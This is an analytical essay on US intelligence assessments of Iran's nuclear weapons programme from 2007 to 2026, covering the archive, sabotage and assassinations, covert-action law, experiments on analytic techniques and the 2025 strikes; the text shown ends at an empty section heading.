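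In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its enrichment in return for relief from sanctions, and to answer the inspectors' remaining questions. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), published that December, concluded that Iran's weapons work had been a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 but not afterward. Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, but the calculations were incomplete and fragmented. None of the work had gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. The inspectors had no credible indications of weapons work after 2009.

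They also found no sign of a secret system for producing nuclear material beyond the activities Iran had declared late. This matters for the estimate because its footnote counted covert enrichment as part of the weapons programme.

How reassuring these findings are depends on what the inspectors could see. They suspected that Iran had tested explosives in a large steel chamber in a building at the Parchin military complex. After they asked for access in February 2012, satellite pictures showed Iran covering the building, replacing parts of its walls and roof, and scraping the ground around it. When the agency's head went inside in September 2015, he found no chamber. Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives, but samples taken there contained no trace of those chemicals. The inspectors wrote that Iran's alterations had "seriously undermined" their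 ability to verify anything there.

### The stolen archive

Chin and Lincy (2015), in *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work*, expected this to be the agency's last word on the matter. In early 2018, Israeli agents broke into the Tehran warehouse and took some 55,000 pages and another 55,000 computer files, which Israel estimated to be a fifth of the archive. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented the material on 30 April. Eight days later, President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 agreement. After Netanyahu's presentation, IAEA (2018) only restated the findings of 2015.

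Six researchers from Harvard's Belfer Center travelled to Israel in January 2019 to examine samples of Iran's nuclear archive. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) reported that, if the documents were genuine, Iran's leaders had approved and budgeted for five 10-kiloton nuclear weapons and an underground test. By late 2003 Iran had finished a weapon design and was preparing to manufacture it, though it had hardly any centrifuges running to make the nuclear material. The researchers therefore thought the IAEA was wrong to say that the work never went beyond studies. Iran had also dug a tunnel at Parchin for shaping uranium into weapon parts. Israeli officials told the researchers that both Israel and the United States had known about the tunnel but not its purpose.

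The documents also showed that the halt was partial. Iran had stopped work at its large, identifiable facilities, but the programme's leaders decided in a series of meetings to continue research on the remaining technical gaps. They would do some of it openly, with civilian explanations, and the rest in secret because they could think of no civilian explanation for it.

Arnold and his colleagues were cautious about this evidence. They saw only selected documents, none of them read Farsi, and they had no expert who could authenticate the papers. They could not rule out that the archive contained material favourable to Iran that they had not been shown. Iran denied that the archive was real, but the group found its scope and detail convincing, and the papers fitted what was already public. The documents mostly end in the mid-2000s, so they contain little about what Iran did afterwards.

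The American agencies had judged, with low confidence, that Iran had probably imported some weapons-usable material. Israeli officials said that the archive included a budget for buying highly enriched uranium abroad. The budget does not show that Iran ever bought any, but it makes the agencies' judgment look more reasonable.

### A halt or a dispersal

Albright, Andrea Stricker and Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, argued against the estimate in *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran’s Nuclear Weapons Program*, using archive documents and slides supplied by Israel. They described eight meetings in August and September 2003 at which Iranian officials discussed how to divide the warhead project into overt and covert parts. One official insisted that the number of staff would not fall. According to a planning document, the covert part was to work towards completing the existing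 timetable for building nuclear weapons. On 25 October Fakhrizadeh wrote that the aim was to "announce the closure" of AMAD while continuing special activities under the heading of scientific development.

They concluded that the agencies had been wrong to say that Iran halted its programme in 2003, or that it had not restarted it by mid-2007. By their account, Britain, France, Germany and Israel had thought all along that the work was continuing on a smaller scale. They also cited a 2007 document, obtained by The Times of London, that set out a four-year plan for research on neutron sources, which can start the chain reaction in a bomb.

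The minutes are good evidence of what Iranian officials intended in the late summer of 2003, but weaker evidence of what happened next. An organization told to close may plan to save as much as it can, then fail because it lacks money or its superiors lose interest. The IAEA's information about later years describes scattered calculations, which is less than one would expect from a team still working to its old timetable, but roughly what inspectors might find if the team had become good at hiding. Iran had not built a weapon by 2024, two decades after the supposed timetable. This is hard to reconcile with a programme that merely continued in secret, and fits better with leaders who wanted to keep the knowledge and the people in case they changed their minds.

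The two sides also disagree less than their language suggests. In a later memo for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, Albright, Heinonen and Stricker themselves wrote that Iran had decided to "downsize" its weapons programme and halt the AMAD Plan (FDD 2019). The disagreement depends largely on how small a programme can become before it counts as halted. The estimate's footnote included weapon design in the programme but set no minimum scale. If any design work counts, including modelling a nuclear device on a computer, Iran was probably running a nuclear weapons programme in 2005 to 2009, but there is little evidence of one after 2003 if a programme has to be an organized effort to produce a weapon.

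| Judgment in 2007 | If Iran really halted | If Iran dispersed the work |
|---|---|---|
| Military bodies worked on nuclear weapons until autumn 2003 (high confidence) | Right | Right, though the work had gone further than anyone knew |
| Iran then halted the programme (high confidence) | Right about AMAD and its large facilities | Wrong, because Iran reorganized the work |
| Iran had not restarted it by mid-2007 (moderate confidence) | Right, if scattered modelling does not count | Wrong, because it had never fully stopped |
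| Gaps in the intelligence allowed only moderate confidence that the *entire* programme had halted (Energy Department and National Intelligence Council) | A sensible caution | The best judgment in the text |
| Iran stopped mainly because of international pressure (high confidence) | Right, though fear of invasion may have mattered more than diplomacy | Pressure made Iran hide the work, not abandon it |
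| Iran was at least keeping the option open (moderate-to-high confidence) | Right | Right, but too weak |

The estimate was therefore right about the largest change but too confident about how complete it was. The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council, which had been less sure than the other agencies, made the most accurate judgment.

The judgments about uranium have held up too. The agencies had expected Iran to become able to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015. By November 2011 Iran could enrich uranium to 20 per cent, which takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. When it signed the 2015 agreement, American officials thought it could have made enough for one bomb in two or three months.

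Fordow is a harder case. Iran built this enrichment plant under a mountain near Qom and admitted to it only in September 2009. Iran said it had started construction in the second half of 2007, just after the period the estimate covered, but the IAEA had satellite pictures of construction there from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006. If Iran was already building a secret enrichment plant in 2006, part of what the footnote called a weapons programme was under way when the agencies judged that it probably was not. But Fordow had not enriched any uranium by then, and nobody outside Iran knows when Iran decided to use the site for enrichment.

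### Changes of wording up to 2024

The United States received a full copy of the archive, and its agencies kept their view. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (March 2024) still reported that, according to American intelligence, Iran had halted its weapons programme. From 2019, however, the agencies also used a narrower formula, telling Congress each year that Iran was not undertaking the "key" activities needed to produce a testable nuclear device. This could be true even if Iran had dispersed its programme and continued small research projects that did not include those activities.

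ODNI (2024) dropped the formula in July 2024 and wrote instead that Iran's activities since 2020 had left it better placed to make a nuclear device if it decided to. FDD (2024) took the omission to mean that the agencies no longer believed weapons work had paused. But an American official told The Wall Street Journal that the agencies still did not think Iran was building a weapon, according to the Iran Primer's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran’s Nuclear Advances*. In *Researchers*, a report for Voice of America, Lipin (2024) wrote that Iranian scientific modelling seemed to have influenced the change.

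In a further report later that year, ODNI (2024) stated that Iran was "not building a nuclear weapon" as of 26 September 2024, though its stocks of uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent were still growing. Just Security's *Why War?* (2025) records that the agencies repeated the main judgment in March 2025, three months before the United States bombed Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) now attributes the finding of a halt to "past" assessments and calls the programme's present status unclear.

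"Halted its programme", "not undertaking key activities" and "not building a weapon" are different claims, and readers who followed these reports would have needed to notice this. Iran could be doing preparatory research, which would contradict the first claim but not the last. Directive 203 requires analysts to explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones, but outsiders had to work out the difference from a sentence missing from the one-page July report.

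### Sabotage at Natanz

In February 2008 Goodman and Bowen wrote that the estimate had removed any grounds for military action against Iran for the foreseeable future. By then the United States had chosen another way to attack the enrichment plant at Natanz. David Sanger of The New York Times reported in June 2012 that Bush had authorized a cyber sabotage campaign in 2006, codenamed Olympic Games, and that American and Israeli specialists had developed it together. The malicious software used in the campaign is publicly known as Stuxnet. Neither government has formally acknowledged responsibility.

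The 2007 estimate cannot have caused the turn to sabotage, because Bush had already approved the operation while his agencies were still telling him that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons. But he kept it going after they changed their assessment, and he seems to have used covert action to help resist pressure for a strike. Sanger reported in January 2009 that when Bush refused Israel's request for bunker-busting bombs, he told the Israelis that he had authorized new secret efforts to undermine Iran's nuclear programme. Sanger also wrote that Bush urged his successor, Barack Obama, to preserve the cyber campaign, and Obama accelerated it.

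The worst known damage came in late 2009 and early 2010. Albright's institute estimated that the sabotage had destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed at Natanz. By the IAEA's count, the number of machines enriching uranium fell from about 4,900 in mid-2009 to under 3,800 early the next year. The software spread to computers in other countries, which is how security researchers discovered it in 2010. That November, President Ahmadinejad admitted that it had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

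People disagree about how much the sabotage delayed Iran. Officials in the Obama administration told Sanger that it had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, but other experts doubted this. Iran replaced the broken machines, and its total output of enriched uranium kept rising through 2010 because the remaining centrifuges went on working. Output might have grown much faster without the sabotage, but nobody can measure that directly, because Iran's early centrifuges often broke down anyway and sanctions made parts hard to buy. The officials who gave the higher estimate also had an interest in the operation's success.

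Iran's response to later attacks on Natanz was clearer. An explosion in July 2020 wrecked a workshop where Iran assembled centrifuges, and another attack cut the plant's power in April 2021. Iran blamed Israel for both. Two days after the power failure, it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent for the first time, far closer to weapons grade than before. Iran may have been looking for an excuse, but if the attack was meant to keep it further from a weapon, it was at best a mixed success.

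### The killing of scientists

Between 2010 and 2012 assassins in Tehran killed four Iranians whom press reports linked to the nuclear programme. One of them, Majid Shahriari, died in 2010. Fereidoun Abbasi-Davani barely survived an attempt on the same day and later headed Iran's atomic energy organization. According to Albright and colleagues, both men had been responsible for measuring neutrons in weapons experiments at Parchin. Another victim, Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, worked at Natanz. Fakhrizadeh was shot dead on a road outside Tehran in November 2020, two and a half years after Netanyahu had told viewers of his archive presentation to remember the name.

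Iran holds Israel responsible for the killings and has often accused the United States of helping. After Ahmadi Roshan's death, Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, categorically denied any American involvement. Israel has generally refused to confirm or deny involvement, but American and other officials have told journalists that it killed Fakhrizadeh. Most outside observers think Israel was behind the earlier killings too.

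If so, its choice of targets is consistent with the belief that Iran's weapons programme had survived through its people after the buildings closed. The killings may have removed some expertise and frightened other scientists. They also made it harder to find out what Iran was doing. Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, the Iranian parliament passed a law that required enrichment to 20 per cent and, unless sanctions were lifted, restrictions on inspections. Iran reduced the inspectors' access in February 2021. In Debs and Monteiro's model, poorer information of this kind makes a mistaken preventive war more likely.

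### How American law controls covert action

American law defines covert action as an attempt to influence conditions abroad while concealing the government's role. The National Security Act, as Congress amended it in 1991, requires the president to approve each covert action in a written "finding" that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. He must normally sign the finding beforehand, but in an emergency he can decide first and put the decision in writing within 48 hours. A finding cannot authorize an action that has already happened or that would break American law.

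The president must also report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees, normally before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances he can limit the report to eight members of Congress: the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chair and senior opposition member of each committee. If he tells nobody in advance, he must still inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. Members who object to the action can argue with him in private or try to cut off its funding, but they cannot veto it, and secrecy rules bar them from objecting publicly.

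Some secret operations fall outside these rules because the definition of covert action excludes traditional military activities. A separate executive order forbids American officials to take part in assassination, but neither the rules nor the order binds Israel.

Signing a finding makes the president accountable, because he cannot easily claim ignorance later. But the law does not require him to obtain an intelligence estimate first, to say how confident his agencies are, or to attach their dissents. A finding could meet every legal requirement and still depend on a source like Curveball. The eight members might ask about the evidence, but they would usually have to judge the answers without experts they had chosen.

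An estimate can start a wider argument. After Bush published the key judgments in 2007, critics including Kissinger and Bolton spent months attacking them. Even if he had kept the text secret, hundreds of people in Congress and the executive branch could still have read it and questioned him if he had acted against it.

In July 2008, Seymour Hersh reported in The New Yorker that congressional leaders had agreed late in 2007 to provide up to $400 million to expand covert operations against Iran, after President Bush had signed a finding. If his sources were right, a few legislators approved the expansion at about the time the public began arguing over whether the estimate had ruled out a war. The government has never published a finding for the Natanz operation, so outsiders do not know what evidence it cited or whether anyone reconsidered it when the agencies changed their judgment.

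A president could accept the whole estimate and still want to sabotage Iran's centrifuges, because they were part of the declared enrichment that the estimate had left out of its definition of a weapons programme. The estimate made an open attack difficult to defend, but a secret one needed no public defence. The timing supports only a limited inference about the estimate's influence, since Bush had several other reasons not to bomb Iran and had approved the sabotage before the estimate existed. But the United States was still attacking Iran's nuclear programme in secret after 2007, even as it held back from open bombing.

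## Tests of whether the rules improve analysis

The 2007 estimate was largely right about Iran, and its writers had followed the new rules, but this does not show that the rules made them right. To test that, researchers would have to compare analysts who follow the rules with analysts who do not, and decide what counts as an improvement. Analysts could write more clearly, so that readers can see the sources, assumptions and doubts behind a judgment. They could become better calibrated, so that the events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Or they could raise fewer false alarms, which matters most to a country at risk of a mistaken attack.

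An agency can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others. A clearly written, well-sourced report can still be wrong. An analyst who gives every suspected weapons programme a 20 per cent chance of being real is perfectly calibrated if one in five is real, but has not helped anyone tell which programmes are real. An agency can also always reduce its false alarms by raising fewer alarms overall. In the invented example below, an agency examines 100 suspected programmes, of which 20 are real.

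| | Real programmes detected | Real programmes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| If analysts only become more cautious | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| If analysts get better at telling real programmes from imaginary ones | 16 | 4 | 8 |

Both changes halve false alarms, but extra caution also doubles missed threats. Researchers have learned a fair amount about clear writing, a little about calibration and almost nothing about false alarms.

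### Marking reports against Directive 203

*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) says the belief that Directive 203 improves intelligence depends on three assumptions: different people can apply the standards consistently, high marks go to good reasoning, and good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. Marcoci and colleagues tested the first two in what they called the first empirical investigation of the directive's criteria. The research arm of the US intelligence agencies paid for the work.

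The raters were postgraduate students in London who knew how to mark essays but had no training in intelligence. They marked short reports on invented intelligence puzzles, using a version of the rating scale that ODNI's evaluators use. Marcoci and colleagues measured how closely the raters agreed, on a scale where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement below 0.4 counts as poor and above 0.6 as good. The researchers also compared the students' marks with those of more experienced judges who knew the puzzles well.

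| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 30 minutes reading the scale | The same, plus 45 minutes marking a practice report in small groups |
| Raters | 41 | 36 |
| Reports | 27 | 13 |
| Agreement between raters | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Correlation with the experienced judges | 0.29 | 0.61 |

A little practice seems to have greatly improved agreement among raters, but the true effect was probably smaller than the one measured. The researchers chose the 13 reports for the second experiment because raters had disagreed about them most in the first. Some of that disagreement was probably due to chance, so agreement would have tended to rise on a second attempt even without practice. The second experiment was also small, and its margin of error on agreement ran from below zero to 0.89. The results also depended on how the researchers added up the marks. When they weighted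 some standards more heavily than others, agreement rose from about zero to only 0.49.

With practice, raters came to agree more about whether a report explained its uncertainties and considered alternatives, but they still disagreed substantially about its description of sources, its logic and the accuracy of its judgments. Inspectors may therefore be least consistent in rating the standards that matter most, since poor sourcing and poor logic were central to the Iraq error.

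Accuracy is hard to rate partly because an inspector usually cannot know whether a judgment is true. The rating scale's marks for accuracy are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which describe how analysts expressed a judgment. The CIA's 2002 public paper opened with the statement "Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction programs", which was clear and unconditional but wrong.

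*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), a larger study, gives a firmer estimate of consistency. Fifteen people with postgraduate experience in the humanities marked the same 64 reports over four days, after two hours of training. The agreement score for a single rater's marks was 0.37, which is poor. Averaging the marks of three raters raised it to 0.61, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.90, because individual quirks cancel out. Dropping the standard on charts and images helped almost as much as doubling the number of raters.

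Marcoci and colleagues therefore recommend at least three raters for each report. ODNI comes close to this: two evaluators mark each product separately and discuss their marks, and then a third checks them. A single manager reading a draft in a hurry judges it much less reliably.

So trained groups can probably recognize a well-argued report. But both studies tested people who grade reports, and neither compared reports by analysts who had followed the directive with reports by those who had not. They also did not test the third assumption, that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments.

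### Testing the analysis of competing hypotheses

Researchers have tested one technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, on working analysts. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, randomly divided 50 analysts from a British intelligence organization into two groups of 25. One group trained in the technique for half a day and then had to use it on a problem. The other group solved the problem in their own way and trained afterwards.

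The analysts had to work out which of four imaginary tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about the man, such as his languages and whether he had a job. They also knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. The man had taken a truth serum, so they did not have to worry about lies. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the right answer if the facts are independent of each other. The third column below, calculated from the published figures, shows how well the 12 facts fit each tribe compared with the Conda tribe.

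| Tribe | Share of population | Fit with the 12 facts | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 1.09 | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 0.48 | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 1.00 | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 0.44 | 31% |

The facts fit the Acanda slightly better than any other tribe, but there are six times as many Conda, so the man is much more likely to be a Conda. An analyst who ignored how common each tribe is would choose the Acanda. The technique has no step for using such background frequencies, and only 3 of the 25 trained analysts used them, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained ones. The same omission could cause a false alarm about weapons. If very few of the countries that buy some piece of equipment are building a bomb, a bomb is still unlikely when the evidence fits it only slightly better than an innocent use.

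Training made almost no difference to the number of correct answers. Nine of the 25 trained analysts correctly chose the Conda, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who reached a conclusion. The trained analysts were more thorough in some ways. Twenty-three of them identified all the relevant evidence, compared with 17 of the untrained analysts, and 15 checked how much their conclusion depended on their assumptions, compared with one untrained analyst. But only five of the trained analysts followed the technique's central rule of counting only the evidence against each explanation, and nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own grid.

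Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, examined the probabilities that the same 50 analysts gave for each tribe. These should have added up to 100 per cent, but the average total was 154 per cent for the untrained analysts and 177 per cent for the trained ones. The average error was 21 percentage points without the technique and 26 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The trained analysts were much better at recognizing which facts were useful, but this did not make their probabilities more accurate.

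The researchers had more success when they corrected the analysts' answers with arithmetic. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, then averaged the results across all 50 analysts. This cut the average error from 23 points to 9, or by 61 per cent. The improvement is real, but it looks large because the analysts' original figures were so poor. Someone who knew nothing and gave every tribe 25 per cent would have had an average error of about 13 points, and someone who just repeated the population shares about 10. Mandel and colleagues also found that averaging reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount. But averaging helped the analysts as a group to put the tribes in the right order, which it could not do for random answers.

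This is the best experiment on the technique, but it does not show that the technique is useless, because with only 25 people in each group it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The untrained analysts were told to consider all the hypotheses, pick out the most useful evidence and explain why they had rejected the alternatives, so the experiment compared the full technique with a simpler version of the same advice.

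Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. That is plausible for weighing evidence, but the experiment gave the analysts every hypothesis and every relevant fact. An experiment that does this cannot measure whether the method prompts analysts to look for facts they lack. That might have been the grid's most useful effect in the case of the aluminium tubes, where analysts lacked the dimensions of Iraq's declared rocket.

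### Other experiments and a wider critique

Earlier tests were smaller and gave mixed results. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Lehner and others with 24 people, in which the technique reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. It helped only people with no experience of analysis, partly because the experienced ones showed less bias to begin with.

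In *The CACHE study*, Convertino, Billman and colleagues (2008) found much less bias among people who worked alone or in groups with mixed opinions than in groups that started out agreeing. Everyone in the study used a version of the technique, so the result is better evidence about how to choose a team than about the technique. The study had only nine groups of three students, but its finding supports the WMD commission's wish to keep rival teams of analysts.

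Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, point out that previous evaluations had used numerical evidence that participants could assume was perfectly accurate. Those evaluations left out the problem that Curveball posed, so Karvetski and Mandel designed a test with sources of varying reliability. Another experiment tested the version of the technique that the British government teaches its analysts, using a scenario adapted from the Iraq weapons intelligence. The technique had no statistically significant effect on how many participants showed confirmation bias. The published experiments show little or no benefit from the technique as a whole, although some of its steps may help.

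Most other structured techniques have been tested even less. According to Marcoci and colleagues, Stephen Coulthart's 2017 review covered 12 techniques from the US government's handbook for analysts. Researchers had studied only six of them, in 45 studies. Only three had credible research behind them, and only one of those had worked consistently in experiments. Coulthart judged that there was highly credible evidence that the analysis of competing hypotheses was effective. Mandel and colleagues call this conclusion unwarranted because the samples were small and the studies lacked proper comparison groups. Their view now has better support, since their own later experiment had a larger sample and a random comparison group.

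Welton Chang and colleagues argued in a 2018 critique that the techniques could make judgment worse. Analysts who break a hard judgment into many small ones have more chances to make mistakes, and the mistakes can accumulate. Mandel and Tetlock, who both worked on that critique, add in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018) that the techniques leave many decisions to the person using them. Two analysts' grids may look equally rigorous even though one analyst uses "consistent" to mean that the hypothesis makes the evidence likely and the other uses it to mean that the evidence makes the hypothesis likely.

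Mandel and Tetlock also object that training warns against overconfidence but hardly mentions underconfidence. Analysts who have heard the warning may just become less sure of everything, which would lead to fewer false alarms but more missed threats, as in the second row of the table of invented numbers. Bush suspected that this had happened to the analysts who wrote the 2007 estimate.

Richards Heuer, who developed the analysis of competing hypotheses, did not think it needed much testing. In a 2010 online discussion, he suggested that common sense was enough to show that assessing inconsistent evidence generally improves analysis. If a test did not replicate exactly how agencies used his method, he wrote, he would "stick with my common sense judgment". His point about realism was fair, but the CIA's analysts had also relied on common sense when they wrongly concluded that Iraq's aluminum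 tubes were for centrifuges.

Mandel is an author of both papers on the British experiment and both critiques, so much of the case against the technique comes from one group of researchers. Participants in the British experiment worked with pen and paper, and their results may not apply to analysts who use AI.

### Words and forecasts

The argument for the directive's table of probabilities is stronger, because the problem it addresses is easy to demonstrate. In 1951 an estimate described a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". The board responsible for estimates had agreed on that wording. When Sherman Kent, a founder of modern intelligence analysis, asked his colleagues on the board what the phrase meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, according to Mandel and Tetlock.

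Kent's survey is only anecdotal evidence, but it shows that a shared scale could prevent a real misunderstanding among analysts. The scale will help leaders only if they know and use it.

When analysts state probabilities as numbers, an agency can also check its record by counting how often the events they rated at 70 per cent happened. Mandel and Alan Barnes did this with real strategic forecasts in 2014. Mandel and colleagues report that the analysts were underconfident, and that making their probabilities more extreme removed much of the error. An underconfident analyst might say 70 per cent for events that happen 85 per cent of the time, or 30 per cent for events that happen 15 per cent of the time.

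Underconfidence is the opposite of the fault in the Iraq estimate, but it can also lead to a mistaken attack. Suppose a president will attack whenever the chance of a hidden bomb exceeds 25 per cent. If the true frequency is 15 per cent, an underconfident analyst who reports 30 per cent would prompt an attack that a better calibrated analyst would not. Greater modesty therefore does not always make a mistaken attack less likely, because its effect depends on how small a risk the president will tolerate.

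Good calibration on ordinary forecasts may not carry over to secret weapons programmes. Analysts find out within months whether a forecast about an election or a ceasefire was right, and can learn from the result. On Iran's programme, they waited more than a decade for the stolen archive, and experts still dispute what it shows. An attack can also destroy the evidence, so a government might never learn that its alarm was false.

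### The agencies' own evaluations

In a 2008 speech, Thomas Fingar said that data on thousands of products showed that "in aggregate, we're getting better". The data came from evaluations against the analytic standards, and an agency should expect marks to rise when it trains people to meet the criteria it marks them on. The data are therefore reasonable evidence that analysts were following the standards more closely, and so perhaps writing more clearly, but weak evidence of any other improvement.

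John Gentry, one of the strongest critics of the reforms, asked in 2015 whether ODNI had improved analysis at all. The officials he interviewed generally approved of the directive, younger analysts most of all. But according to Marcoci and colleagues, he thought the standards were too broad to be informative. Both he and James Marchio, who traced the history of analytic standards, found that analysts were using many of them long before 2004. If so, comparing analysis before and after the directive would underestimate the value of the standards and overestimate the novelty of the reform. But analysts' earlier use of these standards did not prevent the Iraq error, and an inspector can enforce a written duty more easily than a custom.

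Marchio thought strong tradecraft was more likely to produce the relevant and rigorous assessments that readers value. In 2011, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers had already described the agencies' faith in process standards as "a massive institutional bet" that following them would make judgments more accurate. Richard Immerman, a historian who writes about the reforms, mentions a small set of studies in which good tradecraft and accuracy seemed to go together, but Marcoci and colleagues had no access to them. ODNI could test the link by recording whether judgments come true more often in reports that score well on tradecraft than in reports that score badly.

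### Why one success proves little

The 2007 estimate cannot take the place of such a record. Suppose that analysts answered hard questions correctly 60 per cent of the time under the old procedures, and that the new rules either raised this to 70 per cent or changed nothing. If someone thought these two possibilities equally likely, one correct estimate should raise their probability that the rules had helped from 50 to only 54 per cent. Reliably detecting the improvement would take about 350 judgments under each set of rules. ODNI reviews hundreds of products, so it could collect that many judgments for analysis in general, but not for estimates on secret nuclear programmes.

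The estimate is also a poor test case because people picked it for its fame. Nobody has assembled the less famous estimates from the same years to see how many were wrong. Much besides the rules had also changed since 2002. The agencies had new leaders, Congress was watching them closely, and analysts who had lived through the Iraq inquiries had good reason to be careful even without a directive.

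Largely the same analysts, working under largely the same procedures, reversed their draft of the estimate after new intelligence arrived, so the new evidence changed their conclusion. The procedures may have helped them test that evidence properly and record the Energy Department's doubts. But no second team examined the intercepted calls under the 2002 procedures, so nobody knows whether one would have reached a different conclusion.

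## The decisions to attack Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Three months later the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. On 28 February 2026 it attacked Iran again, together with Israel. Less than three weeks later Gabbard told the same committee in writing that Iran had not tried to rebuild its enrichment plants between the two attacks. President Bush had written that he could not explain bombing a country whose weapons programme his own agencies considered inactive, but President Trump twice bombed Iran in those circumstances.

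### From the March testimony to the June attacks

*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared* (2025) stated that Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, had not authorized the nuclear weapons programme he suspended in 2003. It also said that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons, and that Iranians were breaking a decades-old taboo on discussing such weapons in public, which probably emboldened those who wanted them. According to *US intelligence says Iran not building nuclear bomb* (Tollast, 2025), the agencies' published report added that pressure on Khamenei to change his mind had "probably built". FDD (2025) contrasted the main judgment with the agencies' 2024 warning that Iran was better placed to make a device if it chose to. The two statements are compatible, because Iran could become more able to make a weapon without having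 decided to make one.

Military planning had already begun. Just Security reports that Prime Minister Netanyahu met Trump in the Oval Office on 4 February and the Israelis shared intelligence that Iran was speeding up its work towards a weapon. By mid-February the American military had drafted three options, ranging from refuelling and intelligence support for Israeli aircraft to an American-led bombing campaign. The American agencies repeated their judgment seven weeks after Israel had presented its case, so they had presumably considered it. In April Netanyahu asked for bunker-busting bombs for an attack on the enrichment plant at Fordow. Trump refused, and American officials pressed Israel to give diplomacy more time.

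On 12 June the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its non-proliferation obligations for the first time in 20 years. Israel attacked the next day. When reporters reminded Trump of Gabbard's testimony, he answered, "I don't care what she said", and added that he thought Iran was very close to having a weapon. Shortly before American bombers took off, Gabbard announced that Iran could produce nuclear weapons "within weeks". Just Security calls this a change of position, made after Trump had publicly said she was wrong. Her testimony described what Iran had decided and her announcement described what it could do, so they could both be true, but she had changed the emphasis to suit the president.

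On 22 June the United States bombed sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan in Operation Midnight Hammer. The war ended in a ceasefire after 12 days.

### The case for attacking

Few people outside Iran disputed the size of its uranium stock. In late May 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran had 408.6 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, up from about 275 kilograms in February. By the IAEA's yardstick, about 42 kilograms of this material is enough for one bomb if enriched further to 90 per cent. Iran had enough for nine bombs and was adding roughly one bomb's worth a month. The British, French and German foreign ministers thought the programme went well beyond any credible civilian purpose.

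With this stock, Iran could quickly produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. In May the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that this "breakout time" was "probably less than one week". General Erik Kurilla, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, told senators on 10 June that Iran could make enough for up to ten weapons in three weeks.

John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, used these facts to argue that it mattered little that Khamenei had not ordered a bomb. At a closed hearing on 17 June, he compared Iran to a football team that had marched 99 yards down the field, and said nobody would believe that such a team did not intend to score. His argument is stronger about warning time than about intentions, because a government that wanted only the option of a bomb, or something to bargain with, might also have built up a large stock and stopped there. If Iran could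 make the material in a week, American agencies might not learn of an order until it was too late to stop Iran. They had needed about four years to discover that Iran had halted its weapons work. But Iran would still have had to turn the material into a working weapon.

Israel claimed to have evidence that Iran had gone further. On 13 June its military said it had identified "concrete progress" on weapon components in recent years, and described a secret plan under which senior scientists were developing every part of a bomb. Israel targeted at least 14 of those scientists. Israeli analysts thought that Iran wanted a bomb more urgently because Israel had badly damaged Iran's allies in the region, especially Hezbollah in Lebanon. They also expected Iran to increase its ballistic missile arsenal from about 2,500 to 8,000 within two years, which would have made attacking Iran later more dangerous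 for Israel.

The Israeli statement gave conclusions without the underlying evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the scientists were building components or doing the kind of preparatory research that American agencies had long suspected. Statements by some Iranians and international officials indirectly supported the claim. Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's nuclear agency, said in February that the country had all the necessary components and knowledge. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in April that Iran had the pieces of the puzzle and might one day put them together. Both men described Iran's capability, and neither said that it had begun to assemble a bomb.

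Supporters of the attacks also doubted that Iran would keep an agreement. Iran had hidden nuclear material and activities at three sites, and the IAEA's board found that it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully with inspectors. NDTV's *'Iran Wasn't Restarting Nuclear Program'* reports that, after the second attack, Ratcliffe told senators that Iran had "no intentions of following through" on the talks it was then holding with Trump's envoys. But when Trump withdrew from the 2015 agreement, inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was observing the limits it set. Iran's record therefore gives clearer reason to doubt its openness than to conclude that it would have broken any deal.

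### How much the 2025 attack destroyed

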